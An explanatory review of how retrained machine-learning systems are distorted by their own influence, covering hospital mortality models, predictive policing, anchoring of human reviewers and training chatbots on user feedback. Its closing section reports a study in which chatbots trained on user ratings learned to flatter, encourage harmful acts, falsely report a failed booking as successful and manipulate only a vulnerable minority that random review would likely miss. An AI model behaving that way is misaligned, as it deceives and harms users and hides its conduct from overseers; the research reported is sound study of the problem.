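Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give a general rule for this process. Let *y* be 1 if a patient would have died without the model's influence and 0 otherwise. The recorded label *ŷ* is then:

- 1 if *y* = 1;
- 1 with probability *p* if *y* = 0 but the model predicted death;
- 0 in all other cases.

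The researchers trained models on records from 1996 to 1998, retrained them every year and tested each version on the following year's patients. Most of their simulations set *p*, the probability that a false alarm becomes a positive label, to 1. They call the result error amplification, because the model's errors enter later labels and retraining strengthens them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die with normal care. The model predicts death for 80 of them and for 180 of the 900 who would survive. With normal care, only 31% of its predictions of death would be right (80 of 260). But if *p* is 1, all 260 patients die and every prediction of death is recorded as correct. The model also appears to have predicted 93% of deaths (260 of 280), although it identified only 80% of the patients who would have died with normal care. If the next version repeats these false alarms and adds new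 ones, its score on the recorded labels can stay as high.

A hospital can't detect this with a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about current patients but doctors don't see the predictions. Such a trial would correctly measure the false-positive rate as 20%. But the hidden predictions can't change treatment, so the trial can't show what happens to the labels once doctors start using the model.

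Adam and colleagues describe *p* = 1 as a worst case, and a real hospital would surely notice if deaths nearly tripled. A value that high is more plausible in other products. In the earlier example of a mail provider that treats silence as approval, few users would see anything wrong, but *p* is 0.98 because 294 of 300 wrongly blocked messages became spam labels.

### What speeds up error amplification

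Developers often choose a model's threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases the model catches. On the intensive-care records, this produced a false-positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues found another threshold with a slightly lower F1 score and a false-positive rate of 0.09. After a few years of retraining, models with the lower rate generally had a better AUC. The researchers recommend simulating several updates before choosing a threshold, rather than choosing the one that performs best at launch.

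More powerful models were more vulnerable when false alarms were common. A neural network with four hidden layers beat logistic regression, a much simpler model, when it had clean labels and enough data. But with an initial false-positive rate of 0.2 and error amplification, the network deteriorated much faster because it could fit the false labels more closely. At a rate of 0.1, there was no clear difference. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, greatly reduced the deterioration.

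How often a company retrained made little difference if it kept all its old data. If it used only a moving window of recent data, frequent updates were significantly worse, because the clean records from before launch eventually dropped out of the training set. Keeping the original data also limits the damage from model collapse.

Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that enter the labels. In one, simulated people corrected half the mistakes of a model with a false-positive rate of 0.2. In the other, a higher threshold reduced the rate to 0.1, with no corrections. About the same number of false labels entered the first update, but the corrected models did considerably better over time. A higher threshold removes only borderline mistakes, while the simulated people corrected mistakes at random, including those the model was most confident about.

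### Trying to remove the false labels

Several methods try to find mislabelled examples by measuring whether each example helps or harms the model. One retrains the model without the example. Another, Data Shapley, estimates the example's average contribution across many possible training sets. On a dataset about people's incomes, both found randomly placed errors better than chance, but they were worse at finding errors caused by the model. A simpler method, which treats positive labels as suspect when the model was least confident about them, was best at finding those. On a small credit dataset, none of the three found errors caused by the model better than chance.

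This makes sense because a false label from the model agrees with what the model has already learned, while a random mistake is more likely to stand out.

The crudest remedy, leaving every patient whom the model predicted would die out of later training data, worked best on the intensive-care records. In the 2020 study, its results were close to those of removing exactly the false labels. But it also discards patients whose deaths the model predicted correctly, so the only new deaths the model learns from are those it failed to predict. Adam and colleagues note that on these records the remedy improved AUC even without feedback, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to false labels.

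Two other methods reduced the damage in the 2022 simulations. One gives less weight to examples that pull the model away from a set of clean labels, but it slowed learning when there was no error amplification. The other adjusts the training calculation for a known false-positive rate. It takes little computation but worked less well on the income data.

A hospital could also check for feedback by testing, as the 2020 study proposes, whether the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted rises after launch. In the example above, it rose from 80% to 93%. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, the test needed 20 new cases to detect feedback when the false-positive rate was 0.2, and 440 when it was 0.05. When the original training set had only 100 patients, the test found the problem after 30 cases, but by then the false-positive rate had risen from 0.2 to 0.46.

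### Warnings that prevent the outcome

Retraining can also go wrong when people act on a model's correct warnings and prevent the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

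*Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what the next model learns from such records. Suppose a risk score correctly identifies a drug that leads to emergency hospital admissions, and doctors take patients off the drug. A new score trained on the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors may stop taking patients off the drug.

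Suppose 40% of a group would need emergency care without a warning, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the true risk by half a point. The first model predicts 40%, and the extra care reduces the risk to 20%. The second model, retrained on those outcomes, predicts 20%, so patients get less care and their risk rises to 30%. With further retraining, the predictions and the true risk both settle near 27%. If the hospital had kept the first model, the risk would have stayed at 20%, but patients would have kept receiving more care. If each point of predicted risk lowered the true risk by a full point, the predictions would alternate between 40% and 0% indefinitely.

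Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur even when each model fits its data perfectly. They also show that a better method of fitting models can lead to worse observed performance, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. Their analysis assumes that doctors respond to a given score in the same way every time, and that treatment effects wear off before the next round.

When correct warnings prevent harm, the next model underestimates risk and the records make the current one look less accurate than it is. The 2022 study by Adam and colleagues explicitly excludes this problem, which is different from error amplification. In error amplification, false alarms come true, so the next model overestimates risk and the current one looks more accurate than it is. A hospital may have both problems at once, and their effects on its accuracy figures may partly cancel out.

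Liley and colleagues suggest withholding the score for a randomly chosen group of patients and training the model on their data. This data would be unbiased, but those patients would not benefit from the warnings, so the hospital would have to consider whether withholding the score is ethical.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes estimating how much harm a model's alerts prevented. Suppose a model raises an alert for 20% of patients, and 10% of those patients go on to have the predicted event. If extra treatment prevented the event in another 4% of all patients, which is 20% of those with alerts, then the alerts were correct 30% of the time.

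In the simulations, the model never changed, but when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent precision of its alerts was about 65% below its true value, so a true precision of 30% would look like about 10%. The correction recovered the right values, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, so researchers must account for everything that influences both who gets treated and how patients fare. It also assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts.

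### Patrols and crime records

Police records depend on where officers go, so a model trained on them can send patrols back to the same places. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested this with an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The study applied the algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

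That disparity came from the existing records, before any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols, then fed the new records back into it. The algorithm then predicted a larger difference in crime between targeted areas and the rest than it had without the added crimes.

The 20% was an assumption, and the survey was national, so it may not describe Oakland exactly. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions for a police department. It also reports a reply from the company's founders, who found that the arrest rate for people of colour in Los Angeles was about the same whether software or human analysts chose the locations. But that comparison can't show whether either set of locations matched the true pattern of crime.

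*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how far such a loop can go. Red and black balls in an urn represent recorded crimes in two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting mix, so the police never learn that the districts are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the second district, because its ratio of new records to the first district's is always 10% higher than the ratio of patrols, and these records determine later patrols.

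Ensign and colleagues then simulated two Oakland districts. Based on estimated drug use, the district with more recorded crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the problem, because these reports don't depend on patrols. If the reports reflect true crime rates and count as much as crimes found by officers, the urn formula gives the district about 60% of patrols. One district therefore ends up with every patrol only when there is almost no information from outside the feedback loop.

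The proposed correction discards some records of the crimes that officers find. If police spend 90% of their days in one district and 10% in the other, the system discards 90% of the records from the first and 10% from the second. With equal crime rates, 100 days of patrols might find nine crimes in the first district and one in the second. After the correction, an average of 0.9 records would remain for each district. This works on the same principle as inverse propensity weighting, but it discards records instead of giving them different weights. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm in this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio.

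The correction assumes that officers who visit a district find crime at its true rate. It can't adjust for officers who search some residents more closely than others, and it can't recover crimes from a district that police never visit. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented crime, the records could make a heavily patrolled district look safer than it would be without them, just as successful medical warnings can make patients look less at risk than they would have been without the warnings.

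### Retraining without feedback

Recent simulations of hospital models often find that retraining helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested models over six years of emergency visits. Average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 every three months. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a larger benefit in how closely predicted probabilities matched actual admission rates. The average gap was 0.052 without retraining and 0.031 with weekly retraining.

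These studies replay past records, so the models' predictions can't affect who is admitted. They measure the benefit of updating a model as conditions change, but not any harm from feedback. If staff began reserving beds for patients with high scores, those patients might become more likely to be admitted, and the same retraining schedule could have a different effect.

Even occasional confirmation by people can help. *CogCBR* simulated the use of a model that screens people for neurological disease by how they walk. Adding only cases with confirmed diagnoses worked better than also adding the model's own confident guesses, whether doctors followed up 30% or all of the cases. The guesses introduced about 11 wrong labels. The simulation treated every confirmed diagnosis as correct, but a doctor who has already seen the model's answer may be more likely to confirm it.

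### How often people accept a wrong output

The size of the effect in all these simulations depends on assumptions about how people behave. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model's 180 false alarms add 180 deaths to the records if *p* is 1, but only nine if *p* is 0.05. An extra 180 would outnumber the 100 deaths that would have happened anyway, while an extra nine might do little harm to the retrained model. The simulations can't show which value of *p* is realistic.

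The results also depend on which mistakes people accept. Human correction worked well in the 2022 simulations partly because people caught confident mistakes as often as borderline ones. If real doctors mostly override a model when its confidence is low, their corrections may be no more useful than a higher threshold. Doctors' willingness to accept a prediction may also change with workload, experience or the model's recent record, but most of the simulations keep it fixed.

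A hospital could measure this for its own model. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears. They would do this for only a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting care. Asking only afterwards would be unreliable, because the prediction may already have changed the doctor's mind.

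## Experiments on people who check a model's output

People who correct a model have already seen its output, so their corrections may partly repeat it, just as a doctor who has seen a prediction may partly repeat it when giving an opinion. A correction is independent of the output if the person would have given the same answer without seeing it. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a suggestion they have seen, and automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

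Both can affect pre-annotation, in which a model proposes a label and a person checks it. Suppose a mail filter labels 970 of 1,000 messages correctly. An annotator who can't see the filter's answers labels 950 correctly, and only one or two of the 50 wrong labels repeat the filter's mistakes. If the annotator instead sees the filter's answers, accepts half of them without thinking and judges the rest independently, the number of wrong labels falls to about 40, but these include about 16 of the filter's 30 mistakes. The labels are more accurate overall but much less useful for training the filter to correct its mistakes.

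### How far suggestions move people's answers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people who saw a model's suggestions with people who didn't. Its 410 crowd workers made over 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about covid and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels proposed by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

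In the control group, which couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 40% of them. When people could see the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. If people kept every suggestion they would have chosen anyway, they also adopted about seven in ten of those they wouldn't have chosen. Majority voting did little to reduce the suggestions' influence because all five annotators saw the same ones. All five chose a suggested label 8% of the time in the control group and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted.

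The suggestions changed which themes seemed common. The control group found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's plain list found it in 19. A health department using the second group's labels would have got a different impression of why people were vaccinated.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 as if the majority's labels were the right answers. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. The researchers graded the same outputs both times, so neither model had improved.

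The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the increase. People who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better, but they failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the control group.

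Because the task has no agreed right answers, the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. But the higher score is poor evidence that the model is good, since people accepted most of its suggestions. The annotators were crowd workers, and people who know a subject well may be harder to sway.

Suggestions can also introduce a bias that people didn't have before. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants. They showed little bias without recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. The researchers simulated the recommendations and used AI-written résumés, so recruiters with real vacancies to fill might be more careful.

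A small experiment on video had a more reassuring result. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 university volunteers to mark the start and end of events in surveillance-style clips and to label each event, including whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five clips with a model's suggestions and five without. The suggestions reduced the average time per clip by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. The volunteers accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabelled half of them. Their labels matched a human consensus about equally well with suggestions (0.64) and without (0.63), on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

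But this comparison could easily miss a moderate shift. The consensus for each clip combined the labels of all six of its annotators, and on average half of them had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions pulled those people toward the model, they pulled the consensus too. There were some signs of anchoring, since annotators agreed with each other more when they had suggestions (0.67 against 0.62) and nobody deleted a suggested segment outright. However, they used about as wide a variety of labels with suggestions as without them, and much of the added agreement was about exactly when events started and stopped, which is probably harmless.

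The two tasks may also require different amounts of attention. An annotator must watch the clip to adjust the start and end of an event, but can accept a plausible theme at a glance.

### Which mistakes get through

People are much better at catching some kinds of mistake than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, and the main results come from the last seven, of which four were wrong.

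People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what to count, even though the rules were on every screen. On average, they missed about a third of the errors. Their overall accuracy of about 67% implies that they rejected roughly a third of the correct figures too, mainly because 79% of people rejected one figure that took specialist knowledge to verify. A model retrained on these answers would learn not to swap digits, but when it misunderstood the rules, most of the labels would mark its wrong figures as correct.

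Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall, while those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. This is a problem for companies whose most willing testers are enthusiasts.

People who saw three wrong figures at the start did not do clearly better or worse on the rest than people who saw three correct ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% didn't help, perhaps because it was too small or seemed too hard to win. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't tell how many mistakes came from anchoring and how many from the difficulty of the task.

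The direction of an error may also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student exercise that had already been given 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithm had.

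When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 22% larger with the algorithm. When the grade was too lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an algorithm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the AI label made teachers less willing to correct harsh grades, but even with that label, they ended up closer to the fair grade when the error was harsh than when it was lenient.

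In every group, the average teacher gave a grade more than a point away from the one they could read off a checklist. Some of this may be anchoring on the 5, but the experiment can't show how much, because every group saw a suggested grade. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to a strict algorithm because it seems more competent. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about competence only after the grading, and teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague whether the suggested grade was harsh or lenient.

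Expertise can protect people from some mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from detection software and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

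Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that these spots were not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings with and without the software. But the software also helped the least experienced group find all the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it, and the hospital would lose that benefit if it hid the marks.

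With only three people in each group, the experiment can't establish how much experience is enough. It also made deference more likely than it might be in practice, because the radiologists had to look at the software's marks first and had already seen five examples in which the software was right.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and were no more accurate on average with them than without them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. This is a mistake because the same shadow on an image can mislead both a radiologist and a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

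People may also try less hard when a model seems confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions overall, but put in less effort when the AI was confident. This is bad for retraining, because simulations by Adam and colleagues suggest that corrections of confident mistakes are especially useful.

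### When a correction takes more work than an approval

Half the participants in the emissions experiment could reject a figure by marking it as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though Beck and colleagues found no clear difference once they controlled for participants' characteristics.

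Reviewers can become more accurate overall while missing more of the model's errors. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 figures are wrong. When reviewers can reject a figure with one click, they miss 30 of the errors and reject 90 correct figures, for a total of 120 mistakes. When they have to type the right figure to reject one, they miss 40 errors and reject 45 correct figures, for a total of 85 mistakes. Ten more of the model's errors then enter the training data as approved.

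Only rejections take extra work, so the work leads reviewers to approve some outputs they should have corrected. Whether a correction is missing then depends on whether the model was wrong, so the corrections are missing not at random. A model could average out much of the noise from careless mistakes in both directions, but not this bias. The developer can't see which corrections are missing, because each one looks like an approval.

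Some errors also take more work to correct than others. A reviewer can fix a swapped digit in seconds but may need several minutes to work out a total under the accounting rules. Suppose reviewers notice 100 errors of each kind and correct 90 of the swapped digits but only 40 of the wrong totals. Swapped digits then make up 69% of the corrections, although they were half of the errors the reviewers noticed.

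Fear of blame can have a similar effect. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up on anything the software marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, suggests that doctors' decisions can follow a model even when their own assessments don't. When residents (doctors in specialist training) saw a wrong AI estimate but still put the case in the right diagnostic category, they changed their management plan to follow the AI 19% of the time. They chose the wrong category but kept the right plan in only 4% of evaluations. A hospital that used such plans as training labels would record agreement with the model even though the doctor had assessed the case differently.

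### Whether people's unaided judgement changes

A developer can get independent labels by having people work without the model, but regular use of the model may already have changed how well they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy and switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done with the software off. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

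The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found.

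*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used detection software, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. That final rate was not clearly higher than their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

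The Norwegian results don't rule out a decline like the one in Poland, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things. One measured how often doctors found polyps, and the other how often they found adenomas, which are only one type of polyp. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software.

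### Safeguards

The most direct way to get an independent label is to ask reviewers for it before showing them the model's answer. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds.

People who answer before seeing an AI's feedback can still be misled by it, although their first answers show what they thought on their own. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted medical images, then saw an AI's feedback and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

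A developer can therefore keep both the doctor's first answer and the final one, as Adam and colleagues suggested and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. A hospital can use the final answer to treat the patient and the first to test or retrain the model. Comparing the two also measures how often doctors defer to the model. If doctors initially disagree with the model about 100 patients and then switch to its answer for 40 of them, a record of final decisions would contain only 60 corrections.

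Labelling everything blind takes more of people's time and gives up any time saved by pre-annotation. Hiding the suggestions on a random subset takes less time. Suppose a mail provider hides the filter's answer for 1,000 of 10,000 messages, and annotators disagree with the filter on 12% of the hidden answers but 7% of the visible ones. The standard errors are about 1 point and 0.3 points respectively, so the gap is too large to be chance. Seeing the filter's answer suppresses about 40% of the disagreements.

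The provider can then judge the filter on the 1,000 blind labels, which would avoid the kind of inflated score that GPT-4 got in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. It still has to check some of the disagreements, because annotators working alone make mistakes too. If using the filter has made annotators worse at the task, the provider won't see the decline in the blind labels unless it has similar labels from before the filter was introduced. The Schroeder and Gutiérrez teams both compared labels made with and without suggestions, but neither retrained a model on them, so it is unclear how much a blind subset would improve the next version.

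Another safeguard is to make correcting an output as easy as approving it. In the emissions experiment, one-click rejection led people to catch more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work, with one group deciding whether each output is right and another correcting the rejected ones. They didn't test this, but it should remove the first group's reason to let errors through, and the second group could catch mistaken rejections.

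Giving people more information about a suggestion seems less promising. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people accepted most suggestions whether or not they were told that these came from AI. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right but lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

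If the AI is right 90% of the time, those figures imply an average gain of about 3.4 points. A hospital might reasonably show the explanations to get that gain, but its doctors would then correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, so it would need blind labels more when retraining the AI.

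## Experiments that train language models on user feedback

A reviewer who only approves or rejects a model's output may add little to it. A chatbot's user often has information the chatbot lacks, such as what an essay is for or what happened when the code ran, and may mention it in the next message. Developers can collect such messages from ordinary conversations at almost no cost. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from these messages. Several experiments have found that training on users' approval can teach a model to flatter or deceive.

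### Whether complaints help

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied real users in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly comparing chatbots, while WildChat users had free use of a GPT model for everyday tasks and let researchers keep the conversations. The researchers labelled every follow-up message in just over 100 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

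Rewarding praised answers was risky because many of the LMSYS requests that led to praise were attempts to make the chatbot break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage more harmful answers. The researchers therefore focused on complaints.

The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a new answer to each request that had led to a complaint. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini saw only the request. In the other, it also saw the rejected answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers from one version or the other. Training on any answers from GPT-4o-mini was likely to improve these models, so the difference in results between the two versions shows what the complaints added.

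GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 longer, harder requests from real users, taken from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
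| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna scored below its original 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow those requests less closely. For example, if someone asks for a summary and then complains that it has no dates, the model may learn to add dates to summaries for people who don't want them.

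Errors in finding the complaints may also have weakened the results. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for this step too. When they checked it against their own labels for whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation methods hide its benefits. They asked a model to revise a faulty answer, with or without a complaint about it, and checked whether the revision fixed the fault. They didn't train any models.

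The synthetic test started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors of four kinds in each answer. It swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name, or reversed a logical condition. For instance, a command to delete inactive accounts became one to delete all accounts. Gemini also wrote a simulated complaint that explained how to fix the error.

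Because the researchers knew what the error was, they could check whether a revision had removed it. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two models tested, fixed 86% of the errors without the complaint and 96% with it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed just under half without it and about 80% with it. Even when the complaint was only that something was wrong, the rate rose by 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

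The researchers then took 1,000 complaints by real users from ShareLM, a public collection of conversations. They excluded about half of the complaints they found because these reflected one person's needs, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Showing the models the complaint raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

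These figures are much less certain than the synthetic ones. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. People who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with it at a kappa of 0.81 on the synthetic data but only 0.24 on 63 real examples. A real user may say that an answer is wrong without saying what would be right, so a revision can respond to the complaint and still be wrong. The comparison also favours the model that saw the complaint, because Gemini used the complaint to grade both revisions.

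Next, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint, which is closer to how researchers usually compare models. On the synthetic data, it preferred the large model's uninformed revision in 38% of pairs and the informed one in 27%, and called the rest ties. In the 205 pairs where only the informed revision had fixed the error, Gemini chose it 55% of the time. In the equivalent pairs from real complaints, it chose the informed revision 34% of the time when the large model wrote the revisions and 54% when the small model did. Some of those apparent mistakes may have been correct choices, because the researchers used the same uncertain grading to decide which revision had fixed the problem.

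This is probably because a judge misses the same errors as the model it is judging. If a model can't find an error without help, a judge of similar ability may not notice that one revision still contains it, and may choose the more polished answer instead. Gemini did much better on Qwen3-8B's revisions in the synthetic test, choosing correctly 81% of the time, probably because it could easily find errors that Qwen3-8B struggled with. Qwen3-8B chose correctly only 68% of the time when it judged its own revisions.

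This accounts for part of the negative result by Liu and colleagues. They also compared the new LMSYS answers using a reward model, which scored the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of pairs when given only the original request, and in 48% when given the complaint as well. But the explanation fits the WildBench scores less well, because there the trained models answered new requests that nobody had complained about, so GPT-4 had no correction to overlook. A complaint can be very useful for fixing the answer it refers to and still be a poor guide to what other people want.

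### What models learn from thumbs-up

Unlike a complaint, which describes a problem, a thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated how badly a chatbot could behave if developers kept training it on such ratings. The users were all simulated, mostly by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the main model being trained.

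In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the liked replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely. KTO doesn't need to compare two replies to the same message, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect. The retrained chatbot then talked with simulated users in the next round.

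They tried four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and gave bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
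- In advice about risky choices, users were unsure whether to try something such as smoking. Those who did had a good time and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, users' questions revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, despite the chatbot's earlier safety training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic. It is also unsurprising that a model learns to do harm when every user rewards it for doing so.

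They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most now rewarded sound advice, but a susceptible minority still rewarded encouragement of their harmful behaviour. The chatbot could see a short description of each user, which implied that those in the minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98 to the power of 50).

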